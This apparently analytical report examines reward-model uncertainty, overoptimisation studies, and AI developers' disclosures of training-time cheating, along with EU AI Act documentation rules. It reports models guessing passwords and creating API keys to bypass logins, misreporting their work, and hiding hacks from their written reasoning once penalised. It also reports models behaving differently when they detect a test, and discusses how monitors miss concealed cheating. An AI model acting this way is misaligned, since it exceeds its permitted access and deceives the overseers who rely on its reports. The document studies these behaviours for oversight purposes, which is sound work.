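The paper also helps explain why intervals miss the decline. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and half of the proxy's variance is noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, so this kind of noise reduces the gain but cannot make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. An ensemble's spread measures the noise well, but it measures these failures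 only if the models fail in different ways.

### Later tests of the overoptimisation curve

Since 2022, researchers have found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, but a quadratic in d fit about as well.

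*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports gold scores that peaked and then fell during training with rubric rewards. In a medical run, the gold score on a benchmark outside the training data peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72% and the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps, while the training reward averaged almost 95% over the last 200 steps.

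Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the greatest possible gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The amount of optimisation that the data can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

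The experiments on the effect of data used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and a number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold reward rose in line with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning rather than actual training, and a model again supplied the labels.

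Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how much training magnifies a given error in the reward. The five models overrate the long answer by 0.8, although the short one is equally good. Optimal training against this biased reward, with a KL penalty of strength λ, multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by e^(0.8/λ), which is about 7 when λ is 0.4 and about 3,000 when λ is 0.1. The error in the reward is the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot judge its effect from an interval without also knowing how hard the developer optimised. In the researchers' experiments, standard reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short of the theoretical optimum, so a real run might magnify the error less.

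*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) advises reading such studies as evidence of shared mechanisms rather than of one universal law, since their tasks, graders and measures differ. That seems right. The decline after a peak is well established, but constants measured on small models are not a sound basis for predicting a frontier model's peak. Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expected that their formulas might break down for models that could. This warning has become more relevant since 2022.

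### How much ensembles help during training

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles as a remedy in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained a language model from scratch five times, then trained five reward models from each copy for each task, giving 25 per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more on the answers that optimisation produced, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

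The ensembles did help. In one summarisation test, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models that shared one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five separate runs raised it to 90%. But the judge was a bigger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it could share the ensemble's mistakes. When the researchers used a language model not trained on those preferences as the judge, they found more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs.

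Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of error. The researchers explain that the members' scores tend to differ when it is hard to tell which answer is better, but that far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

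More varied judges have not removed the problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The reward depended on the probability an evaluator assigned to the answer being correct. When the model evaluated itself for long enough, its reward kept rising while its accuracy collapsed, and its reasoning filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

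A little outside evidence worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the self-evaluating model the correct answers to 10% of the problems, its accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that addressing shared error requires an outside reference. However, the experiment covered only small models and one set of maths problems, and some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no correct answer to show the model.

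Conformal intervals use human ratings, so they can correct for a shared bias towards length if the raters don't have the same bias. But their guarantee requires exchangeability, which training can break. Pan and colleagues say that a model in training inevitably produces answers outside the reward model's data, and Rudner and Toner add that developers often cannot detect when this has happened.

Developers can respond by collecting new ratings as the answers change. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, would add βd log k to the final true reward. They assume that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the formula still works over short distances. Each new set of ratings also lets the developer recalibrate the intervals, which is useful because intervals from before the run describe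 answers that the model may no longer give.

### What people's choices cannot reveal about their values

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right on average. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. As an example of such a gap, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

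Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing a person's behaviour is never enough to determine what the person wants. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions), but an observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a labeller always picks the more confident answer. She may value confidence and choose well, value accuracy but mistake confidence for it, or value modesty and choose badly every time. Each of these pairings of a reward and a planner predicts the same labels, so collecting more labels cannot show which one is correct.

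Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way scientists settle such ties, does not help here. If a program describes the labeller's true reward and planner, two minus signs turn it into a program for the opposite reward and a planner that always does the opposite of what the reward calls for. The second program is hardly longer than the first. An explanation in which the labeller wants nothing and just behaves that way is even simpler. They prove these results for any reasonable programming language. They also claim that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these empty ones, but they support this with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

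They answer their own argument by adding assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong. People make such assumptions when they recognise each other's mistakes, and they often agree. The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that labellers usually choose what they value more and otherwise err at random. This assumption rules out the absurd explanations, but it also treats any systematic mistake as a preference. If labellers regularly mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher, and the interval around that estimate narrows as labels are added. A developer can test the assumption by having experts check the facts before choosing between answers, then comparing their choices with quick judgments of the same answers.

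### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even if labellers follow the assumed formula exactly, their choices may not fully determine the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what infinite data of various kinds would determine about the reward. Suppose people compare three outcomes without error. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 fit their choices, and so do 0, 9 and 10, because both rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose a model must then choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the first set of rewards favours the gamble and the second favours the certain outcome.

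Labellers' errors can make the data more informative. If labellers err more often when two outcomes are close in value, as Bradley–Terry assumes, the frequency of errors indicates the size of the gap. This works only if people's errors follow that pattern, a dependence that Skalse and colleagues stress.

Often the remaining ambiguity does no harm, because the same behaviour is best under every reward that fits the data. It can do harm when the setting changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and to outcome Y otherwise, and an expert's behaviour shows that the action is worth 1 on average. X could be worth 2 and Y nothing, or the reverse. In a new setting where the action always leads to X, its value is either 2 or 0, and we cannot tell which from the old demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove a general form of this for learning from demonstrations. Comparisons avoid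 this ambiguity, but they provide no information about situations that could not arise in the original setting. An AI agent that receives new tools after training may often face such situations.

Richer feedback can narrow the range. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each settles something the other leaves open. They expect data from several environments to help more than several kinds of data from a single environment, since most kinds leave similar things open. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest recording which answer people prefer and how much better they find it. This would directly distinguish rewards of 0, 1 and 10 from rewards of 0, 9 and 10, provided people use the scale consistently.

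### Averaging people who disagree

A standard reward model gives each response a single score for everybody, so it has to combine the preferences of people whose interests differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats these differences as "hidden context", its term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input.

In a hypothetical example, 100 labellers compare two answers to a question about back pain. Answer A recommends a common painkiller, and answer B first asks about kidney disease. Ninety of the labellers have healthy kidneys and prefer A because it is direct. For them, A is worth one point more than B. The other ten have kidney disease, and for them A is worth 20 points less than B. On average, people are therefore 1.1 points worse off with A. But A wins 90% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 2.2 points higher than B. With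 a million labels from the same population, the interval around 2.2 would be very narrow.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes predicting a range of values for each answer instead of a single value. A wide range suggests hidden context, and a developer can train on a low point in the range to protect people for whom the answer would be bad. The paper leaves open when this method recovers the true range. The painkiller example suggests one limit, because the ten dissenting labels would be the same whether A risked kidney failure or a mild stomach ache. To tell these cases apart, the developer would have to ask labellers about their circumstances and how much was at stake.

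Even with complete information, the developer would still have to decide whether to follow the majority, the average or the people with the most to lose. Each rule gives a different "true" reward, so an interval can be right or wrong only relative to one of them.

### Which intervals capture which errors

The table compares the spread of an ensemble with a conformal interval built on held-out human ratings. "Partly" means the interval widens in some cases and not in others.

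| Source of error | Ensemble spread | Interval from human ratings | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between training runs | Captured | Captured | More training runs |
| Few labels for one kind of answer | Captured, unless the models extrapolate alike | Partly, since coverage holds only on average | Labels for that kind of answer |
| Labellers who disagree about the same answer | Not captured | Captured as a wider interval | Several labels per answer |
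| Bias shared by all the reward models | Not captured | Captured for answers like the rated ones | Known answers or expert ratings |
| Answers that change during training | Partly | Not captured without new ratings | Ratings of the current answers |
| A fault that the rubric or test does not cover | Not captured | Partly, if people rate without the rubric | Planted errors |
| Serious harm to a minority of users | Not captured | Partly | Labellers' circumstances and stakes |
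| Mistakes that most labellers make | Not captured | Not captured | Careful checks by experts |
| Rewards that fit the data but differ in a new setting | Partly | Not captured | Data from the new setting |

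## What do AI developers now disclose about their rewards?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes estimates of how often its models received reward for cheating during training. Google has described a small training run in which a misplaced penalty led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Outsiders can learn something about faulty rewards from disclosures like these, but most of the figures come from AI models that read training records, and the uncertainty intervals don't account for errors those models make in judging the records.

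### General descriptions of training

Stanford CRFM's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of what developers disclose, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. According to a summary on the site aicatnews, the average score fell to 40, with IBM scoring highest and xAI and Midjourney lowest.

In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM scored models that developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Seven companies reported on their own models, and the index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

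A high score means that a company discloses a lot, not that its rewards are accurate. On one indicator, payment for licensed data, a developer can earn the point by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. Another indicator, more relevant to rewards, covers the five largest sources of new human-generated data, which could include the labels people supply for reward models. Google scored 0 on this indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* because it withholds the information for safety and security reasons. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whose preferences Google's reward models were trained on.

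The system cards of late 2026 are long, but their general accounts of training are short. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about a page long (pages 6–7), as is the section on training in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The OpenAI card's chapter on monitorability, or how easily an observer can detect misbehaviour, runs from page 43 to page 70. Its discussion of metagaming in training, which is roughly a model's reasoning about how its work will be tested or graded, takes up less than a page.

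Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, also starts with a short account of training. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data. It then trained the model towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Paid workers chose between answers, evaluated safety and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The account omits how many choices the workers made, how often they agreed, and which graders Anthropic trained on those choices. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic didn't disclose for the previous pair of models.

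DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, is more specific. It explains in its technical report on V4 which kind of grader scored which kind of work. An outsider can work out from this which errors to look for, but would need measurements to know how common they are.

### The environments that rewarded password guessing

Anthropic discloses much more in a later section of the same card, which reviews what happened during training. Part of the training took place in computer-use environments, where the model works with the windows and menus of a simulated desktop. Anthropic explains that these environments are hard to secure because, even if it blocks the command line, a model may still run code through the browser's console or a bookmark that contains a script. The tasks are also so complex that AI monitors often can't tell whether an unusual step counts as a hack.

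Relatively early in the run, Anthropic's staff read some training records by hand and found that certain environments favoured destructive actions. A small fraction of the training tasks opened on a login screen without providing a password, which encouraged the model to guess common combinations such as admin and admin123. In more extreme cases, it created new API keys, the codes that give a program access to a service, to get around the login.

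This is a clear case of misspecification, because a check on whether the model had finished its task could have been right every time and still rewarded the guessing.

Anthropic then tested whether the habit carried over to software set-ups that had not shown the fault in training. Every production Claude model guessed or looked for credentials in 100% of the tasks. Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the environment in more serious ways in about 20% of its attempts. A second test covered other hacks Anthropic had seen in training, such as searching for files containing the answers. Mythos 5.1 hacked in about 15% of attempts on these new tasks.

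Anthropic concludes that credential-seeking generalised widely. That seems to describe the models correctly, but the first test can't show how much this run contributed, because earlier models also scored 100%.

After these findings, Anthropic audited every computer-use environment in the training mix. It flagged around half of them, either because they encouraged hacking or because they gave the model an accessible way to hack. An environment with a usable loophole counts even if the model never found it, so the figure doesn't show that half the rewards were wrong. The figure also counts each environment equally, regardless of how many training episodes (single attempts at a task) it supplied, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of episodes that came from the flagged environments.

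Anthropic has temporarily removed the flagged environments from future runs and added others that discourage hacking, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on the faulty mix.

Anthropic had tried to hack its environments before using them, but with older, less capable models that missed some of the hacks. It also had not rechecked older environments after improving the procedure. A developer's report that it found no exploits is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which model searched and for how long. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these hacks when given much more computing time and better instructions, so a developer could catch some of them before training a stronger model.

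### Published rates of cheating

Anthropic also used AI classifiers to screen training episodes for three kinds of misbehaviour. The main judge, an earlier Anthropic model called Claude Opus 4.8, looked for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and assessed whether each attempt had earned a reward.

| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models | Episodes covered |
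|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward | About 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% | A large family of coding environments |
| False report of its own work | 0.18% | 0.16% to 0.59% | Environments shared with earlier models |
| Misuse of credentials | None flagged | Below 0.01% | A fixed set of older environments |
| Misuse of credentials | 0.43% | No comparable figure | Mythos 5.1's full training mix |

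The first row comes closest to a published error rate for a reward, because it counts cases where the grader rewarded work that didn't deserve it. Attempts to cheat were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shares with recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. If both figures applied to the same episodes, about one attempt in 330 would have earned a reward. Rewarded cheating could therefore fall because the environments are more secure as well as because the model is more honest. Anthropic cautions that each model trained on a different mix of environments, which may explain part of the difference between models.

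The two rows on credentials show why the choice of environments matters. Mythos 5.1 had a rate of 0% on the older environments, which allow a fair comparison between models, and 0.43% on the full mix, which includes newer ones. The 0.43% includes attempts that the model abandoned or corrected. An auditor would need both figures, because developers have had the most time to repair the environments that allow comparison with older models.

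Anthropic built the classifiers for false reports and credentials to flag only clear-cut cases, so the measured rates are likely too low. They can still be useful for tracking changes.

For another measurement, Opus 4.8 looked for episodes in which the model's reasoning mentioned a grader or reward that the prompt had not specified. This happened in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little during the run. In environments that train alignment and harmlessness, the rate was around 5% by the end. Anthropic doesn't think the model was gaming the grader in most of these cases, but a model that often thinks about its grader could be learning to please it. The steady rate in coding gives no sign that training strengthened the habit, although the model could also think about graders without writing it down.

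### The judge's errors and the 95% interval

Anthropic gives 95% intervals with these cheating rates. The intervals show how much the rates might change with another sample of episodes, but they don't account for the judge's errors. Anthropic publishes no error rates for the judge alongside the cheating rates, so readers cannot correct for those errors as a medical researcher would for an imperfect diagnostic test.

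The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cheating that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of innocent episodes that it clears. The judge's flags then include some real cases and some false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

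The denominator is the same J that measures how well a software test separates right answers from wrong ones.

The judge's error rates and the sample size in this example are hypothetical. Suppose Anthropic screened a million episodes and the judge flagged 600 of them, or 0.06%. The judge flags 80% of episodes with cheating and wrongly flags 0.01% of episodes without it. About 100 of the flags are then false alarms and 500 are correct. Those 500 are 80% of the cheating episodes, so there were about 625 in total, a true rate of about 0.06%.

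Now suppose the judge clears 99.95% of innocent episodes instead. About 500 flags are then false alarms and 100 are real, so there were about 125 cases and the true rate is about 0.01%. Lowering the specificity by 0.04 percentage points cuts the estimate to a fifth of its earlier value.

The sampling interval is 0.055% to 0.065% in both situations. Applying the formula to its two ends gives an interval for the true rate of 0.057% to 0.069% with the better judge and 0.007% to 0.019% with the worse one. These corrected intervals don't overlap, and the second is much wider relative to the rates it covers, with an upper end nearly three times the lower.

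The observed rate limits how low the judge's specificity can be. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent episodes, false alarms alone would produce about 1,000 flags, more than the 600 in the example. Its specificity must therefore be at least about 99.94%. That would be excellent for most purposes, but when the behaviour is this rare, every flag could still be a false alarm.

The same hypothetical error rates also change the comparison with earlier models. The next table applies the formula to Anthropic's observed rates, with sensitivity fixed at 80%.

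| Innocent episodes cleared (hypothetical) | Mythos 5.1, observed 0.06% | Lowest earlier model, observed 0.12% | Highest earlier model, observed 0.44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06% | 0.14% | 0.54% |
| 99.95% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.49% |

Anthropic used the same judge for every model. If the judge's error rates were also the same for every model, Mythos 5.1 would still have the lowest rate after correction, and the published comparison would understate the improvement. Mythos 5.1's observed rate is half that of the best earlier model, but in the bottom row its true rate is about a seventh of that model's, before rounding.

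A developer can check for false alarms with little effort by reading a sample of the flagged episodes. In the example, about 83% of the flags are real with the better judge and 17% with the worse one. Carefully reading fifty flagged episodes would normally be enough to tell the two judges apart, whereas reading fifty random episodes would probably find no cheats. Missed cheats are much harder to count because, even with the better judge, only about 125 remain among 999,400 unflagged episodes, or one in 8,000. The developer could instead plant known cheats in the records and count how many the judge catches, though planted cheats may be easier to spot than real ones.

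Human readers make mistakes as well. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside test of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 in which the attempts that the grader had marked as cheating looked, on a first skim, like grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had claimed to use numbers slightly different from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. A quick review would have wrongly lowered the estimate. False positives are also common. Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team warned that many of the positives in their own automated ratings of Gemini were probably false.

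### Cheating that leaves fewer traces

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge is equally good at catching cheating by every model. If one model hides its cheating better than another, its observed rate can be lower even if both cheat equally often. Suppose that the judge raises no false alarms and catches 80% of the cheating by an earlier model but only 40% of the cheating by Mythos 5.1. Observed rates of 0.12% for the earlier model and 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 would then both imply a true rate of 0.15%.

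Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The tests measured what the model can do when researchers ask for it, and they don't show that it hid anything in training. Still, given these results, it isn't safe to assume that the judge was equally sensitive for every model.

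Google disclosed a training run that made this problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details while commenting on the safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, including Gemini 4. Google went back to it to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning.

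Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

Suppose the first part of the run contained 1,000 hacks and the number grew in line with the suspicious features, reaching 1,260 at the end. The model's written reasoning would have omitted 112 hacks at the start and about 459 at the end, so the number of hacks it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have shown a 10% drop in hacking while the real number rose by more than a quarter. A simple count of suspicious words would have been even more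 misleading.

The misplaced penalty was an error in the reward, and Google found its effect by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions. This is good evidence that such an error can happen at a leading developer and weaken monitoring. Google measured the effect in only one small run, so we can't tell from it how much hacking a monitor would miss in a larger model.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that the two models misbehaved equally often. The fall in monitorability may not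 affect this monitor very much, but a reader still needs an estimate of the monitor's sensitivity for each model before treating the lower count as an improvement in behaviour.

OpenAI has since added misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, which it says uses significant compute. The monitoring will produce far more records. A larger sample narrows the sampling interval but doesn't account for behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

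### Tests of the finished model

Developers also test finished models for cheating, and these tests could in principle fill gaps in the training records. The newest Claude models make it harder to fill the gaps this way. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Within two days, peralice had run Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

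With the added line, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The chart has 95% intervals, but peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The main comparison also used a single, obviously artificial environment. Still, the result shows that a precise figure can depend on one sentence in the prompt. A developer could run thousands of attempts and get a narrow interval around 7%, but that interval would be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in situations it doesn't treat as tests.

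Anthropic also measures evaluation awareness. An AI investigator examines readouts of the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the newest system card that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of the records from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

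The criticism is that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is fair, because the 43% figure measures how often the problem arises, and a reader who wants to adjust the audit's other results needs to know its effect. Training episodes have an advantage here because they record what the model did while it was earning rewards. That record is direct evidence of what training reinforced, whether or not the model thought it was being tested.

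### Corrections after publication

System cards can change after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and added a list of changes two days later. Most of the entries are small. Anthropic corrected a model's name on figures in three sections, the description of one figure's results, and the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also has a change log.

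A dated list lets an auditor see which version of a figure a company relied on at release. Without one, readers may not notice when figures change between cards. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that its comparison values for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the values it published at launch. Someone who plots a trend from several cards could therefore think OpenAI had revised a measurement when it had actually updated the model.

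Anthropic corrected some errors before publishing the Fable 5.1 card. In one set of security tests, it discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models think, and it reported results with the corrected settings. It also had an AI model, Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found no material misrepresentation and noted that staff had corrected one comparison during drafting after finding a bug.

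The reviewing model's reservations were about what Anthropic had left out, including two observations from outside partners. Anthropic says it cannot describe these without the partners' approval and considers them less concerning than an incident it did report. This kind of review can check a summary against internal records, but it can't find a reward error that nobody in the company has noticed. Because the reviewer is one of Anthropic's own models, an outside auditor would also want to see the underlying records.

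The credential-guessing case could call for a more important kind of correction, a note in an earlier model's card. Anthropic had not rechecked its older environments, and earlier Claude models also guess credentials, so the audit's results may apply to models whose cards came out before the audit. An error in a reward can remain relevant for as long as people use a model trained on it. Users of an earlier model would find a note in its own card more useful than a discussion in its successor's.

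### Uncertainty about learned rewards

Neither Anthropic's training review nor Google's account of the misplaced penalty includes an error interval for a learned reward, such as the score from a reward model or a rubric grader. OpenAI's chapters on training, alignment and monitorability for GPT-6 Astra have no section on the subject. These documents come from only three companies, so a developer may have published such an interval elsewhere, and a long card could contain one under a less obvious heading.

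The published cheating rates can't fill this gap, because they cover only behaviour that leaves evidence, such as opening a file of hidden answers. Suppose a model writes a letter of condolence that is too long and too flattering, and the grader gives it a high score. A judge could not point to a step at which the model cheated, because it used only the materials it was given and reported its work accurately. Anthropic's classifiers for cheating, lying and credentials would correctly not flag the episode, even though the reward was wrong. To find that error, someone would have to compare the grader's scores with the judgments of people who had read the letters.

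## What must developers tell regulators and auditors?

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any American law to requiring reports on reward uncertainty. Developers must document what their models are designed to optimise for, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand further information and fine companies for misleading answers. But the Act does not explicitly require an error estimate for a reward, and neither do the laws of California and New York or the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

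### What the AI Act requires on training

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers have extra duties if a model carries "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. According to European Commission guidance, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as it did for most frontier models.

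The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that developers must keep. The entry most relevant to rewards covers training methods, key design choices, "the rationale and assumptions made", and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Reinforcement learning optimises a model for its reward, so the last phrase can naturally be read to include the graders. "Assumptions" could cover the Bradley–Terry assumption that labellers usually choose what they value more.

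A developer could also give a much shorter answer, such as "The model is designed to be helpful and honest", which describes the goal of training but not the score used in its place. The annex requires numbers for parameters, data points and computing power, but not for the gap between the goal and the score. All of its entries apply only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

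For models with systemic risk, developers must add evaluation results, their method for identifying limitations and, where applicable, a description of alignment and fine-tuning. A developer could choose to describe a grader's errors here too.

Developers send the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only when the office requests it. Companies that build products on a model get a separate list of information under the AI Act's Annex XII. That list includes the type and origin of the training data but has no entry on what the model optimises for. A firm making software for hospitals would therefore not automatically learn that a medical grader had favoured long answers.

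### The model documentation form

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must convince the European Commission that its own approach is adequate. Most of the relevant developers of advanced models have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

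Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* turns Annex XI into a form. Its entry on the training process has a recommended length of 400 words and includes a sample answer. In the sample, a model first learns to predict the next word and then trains on a dataset of human preferences "to align the model with human values". The sample doesn't include how many people supplied the preferences, how often they agreed, or how well the resulting reward predicted new choices. A developer that gave only this much detail would comply with the form, but the AI Office couldn't estimate reward uncertainty from the answer.

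The form is stricter about other quantities. Developers must give the AI Office the parameter count, the computing power used in training and the energy consumed to at least two significant figures. They must also describe how they measured computing power and energy, but they need not give an error range for either. A developer could therefore report 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations whether its estimate was accurate to within 2% or 40%.

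Preference data can also be too small to change the reported totals. The form's example of a dataset size is 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, the word fragments that models read. At two significant figures, the smallest visible change is 10¹² tokens. A million preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each would total 10⁹ tokens, a thousandth of that. The developer could describe the labellers in an entry on how it obtained and annotated its data, but the form does not require a separate count of their judgments.

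Companies building on the model don't receive the training entry. They can ask for extra information they need to understand the model's limitations, and signatories have promised to provide it, normally within 14 days. A hospital software firm that suspected a problem with children's doses could ask this way, though it would have to know what to ask for.

### Model reports and stated uncertainty

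The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is much more demanding. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report must describe the training method at a high level, justify the decision to release, and include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk.

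Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may use a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate". They must then leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the sources of the risk, the assessment, and the effectiveness of safeguards. The chapter gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what the margin should take into account. Developers must therefore consider uncertainty, but they can describe it in words rather than numbers.

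None of these rules mentions rewards, but a faulty reward could fall under them indirectly. Samwald and colleagues list "misalignment with human intent" as a possible source of systemic risk and require every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control. The training environments in which Anthropic's model earned rewards by guessing passwords would be relevant to that assessment. If a developer didn't know how many of its environments had such faults, it would have to widen its safety margin.

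Each step in this argument is open to dispute, and the developer, who judges first, could decide that tests of the finished model are enough. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it, because systemic risk is a flexible legal category. For example, a developer cannot tell from the Act's text how large or dangerous a reward error must be to belong in the report.

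The chapter uses its most statistical language for the quality of model evaluations. Developers can demonstrate this quality with, for example, large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, or reports of how often human annotators agreed. Such information would also be useful about a grader, but the chapter's examples apply to evaluations of systemic risk, not to graders used in training. The distinction is less clear when a developer cites training records as safety evidence. If it relied on an AI judge's count of cheating in training to argue that a model was safe to release, it would be hard to describe the evaluation's quality without giving the judge's error rate.

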